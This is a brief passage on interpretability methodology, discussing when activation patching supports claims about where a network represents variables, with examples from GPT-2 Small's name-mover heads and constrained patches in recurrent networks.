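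*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. But a researcher who already knows which components write a feature and which ones read it can check whether a patch acts through them. In GPT-2 Small's name task, for example, a patch that changed the answer without changing the attention of the name-mover heads would be suspect.

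Researchers can also use a theory of the mechanism to set the form of the patch in advance, as Csordás and colleagues did with recurrent networks. Their patch could do little to solve the task itself and could have failed, so its success is much stronger evidence than a perfect score from an unrestricted map.
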